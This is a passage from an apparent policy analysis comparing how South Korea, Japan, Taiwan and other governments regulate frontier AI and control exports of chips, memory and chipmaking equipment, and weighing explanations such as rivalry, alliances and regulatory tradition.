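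South Korea also sees models later than Britain, which has early access without a legal duty. South Korea's AI Safety Institute had evaluated 42 models by August 2026, all after release, and no legal or institutional channel existed for earlier access, according to Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026). South Korea does have a legal duty, but it does not provide early access.

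South Korea based its compute threshold partly on foreign rules. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* says officials considered overseas rules, including the American standard of 10^26, and compares South Korea's figure with the EU's 10^25 and California's 10^26. This is direct evidence that not every government simply follows its own tradition. *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), from the American technology policy think tank ITIF, objected that compute does not reliably predict risk and proposed testing deployed systems instead.

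The higher threshold suits South Korea's industry. The government is supporting four teams that build Korean foundation models, and Epoch AI included models from all four in its list of notable models, according to Shin & Kim's *4개 정예팀 독자 AI 파운데이션 모델* (2026). These developers can use much more compute before they reach the threshold of 10^26. But the government's conditions initially covered no foreign models either, even if its main aim was to regulate them.

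American controls have given officials another reason to support local developers. In August 2026, Ha Jung-woo, vice chair of the presidential council on AI strategy, cited the American action against Anthropic's Mythos 5 and warned that restrictions on frontier models could return at any time (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*).

South Korea is the hardest case for the idea that governments restrict exports of products their companies dominate. AI processors cannot work well without high-bandwidth memory, and Korean companies lead the market for it, but the Korean government appears to have no export control of its own on it. Until recently, the government lacked a clear legal basis for acting alone. According to Kim, Kim and Kim (2025) in the Chambers guide *Sanctions 2025*, a July 2024 amendment allowed it to impose export controls independently of the international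 regimes, but it had not yet used this power. The guide describes Korean controls as generally aligned with those regimes.

Farrell and Newman's requirement for suitable domestic institutions can explain why Korea held back before July 2024, but not why it has done so since. The American control on memory is a better explanation, because a Korean rule would add little to it. Korean companies also have a lot to lose in China. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* reports that Samsung and SK Hynix, which run factories there, have needed temporary waivers from China's requirement for domestic equipment. Korea would put those waivers at risk if it restricted memory sales.

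American incentives may have had some effect on other goods. In September 2024 the United States exempted some countries from certain licensing because they had equivalent controls, but South Korea was not among them, according to The Asia Business Daily's *US Quantum Computing and Next-Generation Semiconductor Export Controls*. Three months later South Korea proposed to control 21 more items. These included quantum computers and cooling systems for very low temperatures, which many other countries already controlled, according to The Asia Business Daily. The additions took effect on 28 February 2025, according to Global Trade Alert's *Republic of Korea* (2025).

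### Japan restricts machines and leaves developers almost free

Japan's AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025, has no compute threshold and no fines for developers. It asks companies to cooperate with government policy, and it lets officials investigate harmful uses of AI and give advice. If governments regulated to restrict foreign developers and spare their own, we would expect a stricter law from Japan, which imports most of its frontier models. Regulatory tradition fits the law better, since Japanese ministries have long relied on guidance that companies usually follow without a formal order.

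Japan's export rules are much firmer. Since 23 July 2023, companies have needed a licence to export more than 20 types of advanced chipmaking equipment from Japan to any country. Akin notes that the list covers more types than the Dutch controls of the same year, including machines for cleaning, etching and depositing material on wafers. Exporters to some destinations can use bulk licences. Unlike the United States, Japan did not restrict what its citizens may do to help advanced Chinese factories.

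Japan's place in the supply chain and its alliances could each explain its export controls. It makes machines that Chinese factories need, and it acted after talks with the United States and the Netherlands. Its trade minister said the government was introducing measures it considered necessary, following discussions with "allies and like-minded countries". The timing fits the alliance explanation better, because Japanese firms had been strong in chipmaking equipment for decades before the controls.

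Sources disagree about how freely Japan can impose export controls. CSIS writes that the Dutch and Japanese governments cannot unilaterally control goods that the Wassenaar Arrangement does not already cover. But Akin's account of the 2023 rules shows that both governments imposed such controls, and the Japanese trade ministry said its measures would "supplement" Wassenaar. CSIS's claim that further controls would require difficult domestic procedures is better supported. Japan nevertheless proposed wider controls on semiconductors and quantum computers in early 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *After the US, Japan and the Netherlands Set Advanced Technology Export Barriers*.

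### Taiwan has the strongest chokepoint and uses it carefully

Taiwan's legislature passed an AI Basic Act in December 2025. It sets principles for government agencies and directs them to develop ways of classifying risk, but it includes no compute threshold or fines for developers. Taiwan has no frontier developer to protect, so an explanation based on where developers are located would again predict stricter rules than the government adopted.

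Dominance in chip production does not lead directly to export controls. If it did, Taiwan would have the strictest ones. TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, and companies package nearly all of them in Taiwan, so Epoch AI can use Taiwanese customs records to track them around the world. Epoch AI also estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in the chip supply as the United States.

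Taiwan does have its own controls. It requires licences for strategic high-tech goods and bases its dual-use list largely on the EU's. In June 2025 it added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to its list of restricted buyers, years after the United States restricted both. Officials also limit how soon TSMC can use its newest manufacturing processes in factories abroad, which protects Taiwan's lead even over friendly countries.

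In September 2025 Taiwan announced restrictions on chip exports to South Africa, which had tried to move Taiwan's representative office out of the capital, but suspended them within days. Taiwan was clearly trying to use a chokepoint as leverage in a dispute that had little to do with AI or military technology. It has far more reason to fear China, yet it has mostly followed American controls on chip sales there and has continued to sell China many less advanced chips.

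Restraint may be sensible for Taiwan. China is a major customer as well as a military threat, and suddenly cutting off sales could provoke the conflict Taiwan wants to avoid. The United States already restricts the most advanced products, so the Taiwanese government can keep them from Chinese military users without taking all the blame.

### Which explanation survives?

Rivalry and alliance explain outward measures best. They account for the timing of the Dutch and Japanese controls and for the British and European chip rules, which a country's position in the supply chain cannot explain. China's measures often followed American or Dutch actions. Taiwan's restrictions on Huawei and SMIC also fit this explanation, although they came late.

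Alliances help to explain why Britain and the Netherlands both introduced controls, but the countries' positions in the supply chain better explain the controls' effects. Britain's chip rule barely changes what Chinese companies can buy, whereas the Dutch government can keep them from getting an extreme-ultraviolet machine anywhere in the world.

The United States provides some of the strongest evidence that rivalry alone does not explain chip policy. It approved large sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies in the same year that members of Congress pressed the Dutch, through the MATCH Act, to restrict more of ASML's older machines. The rivalry continued, but the administration gave more weight to Nvidia's sales and to keeping Chinese buyers dependent on American products. CSIS similarly defends exports, arguing that the United States loses leverage as it sells less. Officials who see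 a country as a threat can therefore support either restricting or allowing sales, depending on whether they think sales strengthen that country or make it dependent.

South Korea is the other difficult case. It relies on American protection and produces memory that Chinese AI developers badly need, but it appears to have left restricting that memory to Washington. The Netherlands also resists further American demands. These governments seem to cooperate until a control would seriously hurt their most important companies.

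None of the explanations works as well for domestic oversight. Tradition helps to explain why the EU regulates models when they reach the market and why China tests what chatbots say, but it does little to explain how strict the rules are. The location of developers fits the EU's approach and perhaps Australia's, but not that of the UK, Japan and Taiwan, which import most of their frontier models and place few duties on them. Elections, recent accidents and the priorities of particular ministers probably explain much of the rest, but they are harder to use for prediction.

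The cases also overlap, so the seven governments provide fewer than seven independent tests, which weakens any count of successes. South Korea looked at the American threshold before choosing its own, and the British and EU chip rules contain the same arithmetical mistake.

### Are export controls and safety laws comparable?

Export controls and AI safety laws have different purposes, so comparing their strictness could mislead. Chip controls are meant to keep a military rival weaker, while reporting duties are meant to keep a company's own products from causing harm. A government that restricts chip exports but regulates domestic AI lightly is not necessarily inconsistent, just as it can ban arms sales to an enemy while equipping its own army.

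No common scale exists for comparing the strictness of a chip licence with that of a duty to report an incident, and a government may have good reason to trust a domestic company more than a foreign army. But chip controls and domestic oversight have overlapping purposes. The Bureau of Industry and Security justifies its chip controls partly by the danger that advanced models could help with weapons and cyber-espionage. A model trained in California could help with both if its safeguards failed.

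Domestic oversight and chip controls are most closely connected when it comes to theft. A foreign laboratory that steals a model's weights gets the product of a large training run without buying the chips to train it, so chip controls protect less if domestic developers have poor security. The EU requires providers of the most capable models to protect them against cyberattacks, whereas the United States has no general federal duty of this kind. It is useful to compare how much each government does about the same danger at home and abroad, without combining the two into one score.

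A different objection is that a government with little to withhold, such as the UK's, will withhold little whatever its preferences. British export figures are not evidence of whether ministers would block exports of a vital chip, because no British factory makes one.

This is a good reason to disregard low volumes of blocked trade, but the law is still informative. Britain and the EU wrote licence requirements for chips they hardly produce, so a government can adopt strict rules even when it has little to withhold. Governments that do have something to withhold also differ from one another. Japan and the Netherlands require export licences for advanced chipmaking machines, China requires them for minerals, Taiwan restricts sales to some buyers, and South Korea has apparently left American rules to control exports of its memory chips.

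The objection still weakens the evidence. Outside the United States, only these five governments have a major chokepoint in the AI supply chain, and four of them depend on American military support. It is therefore hard to tell how much of their behaviour comes from having something to withhold and how much from relying on American protection.
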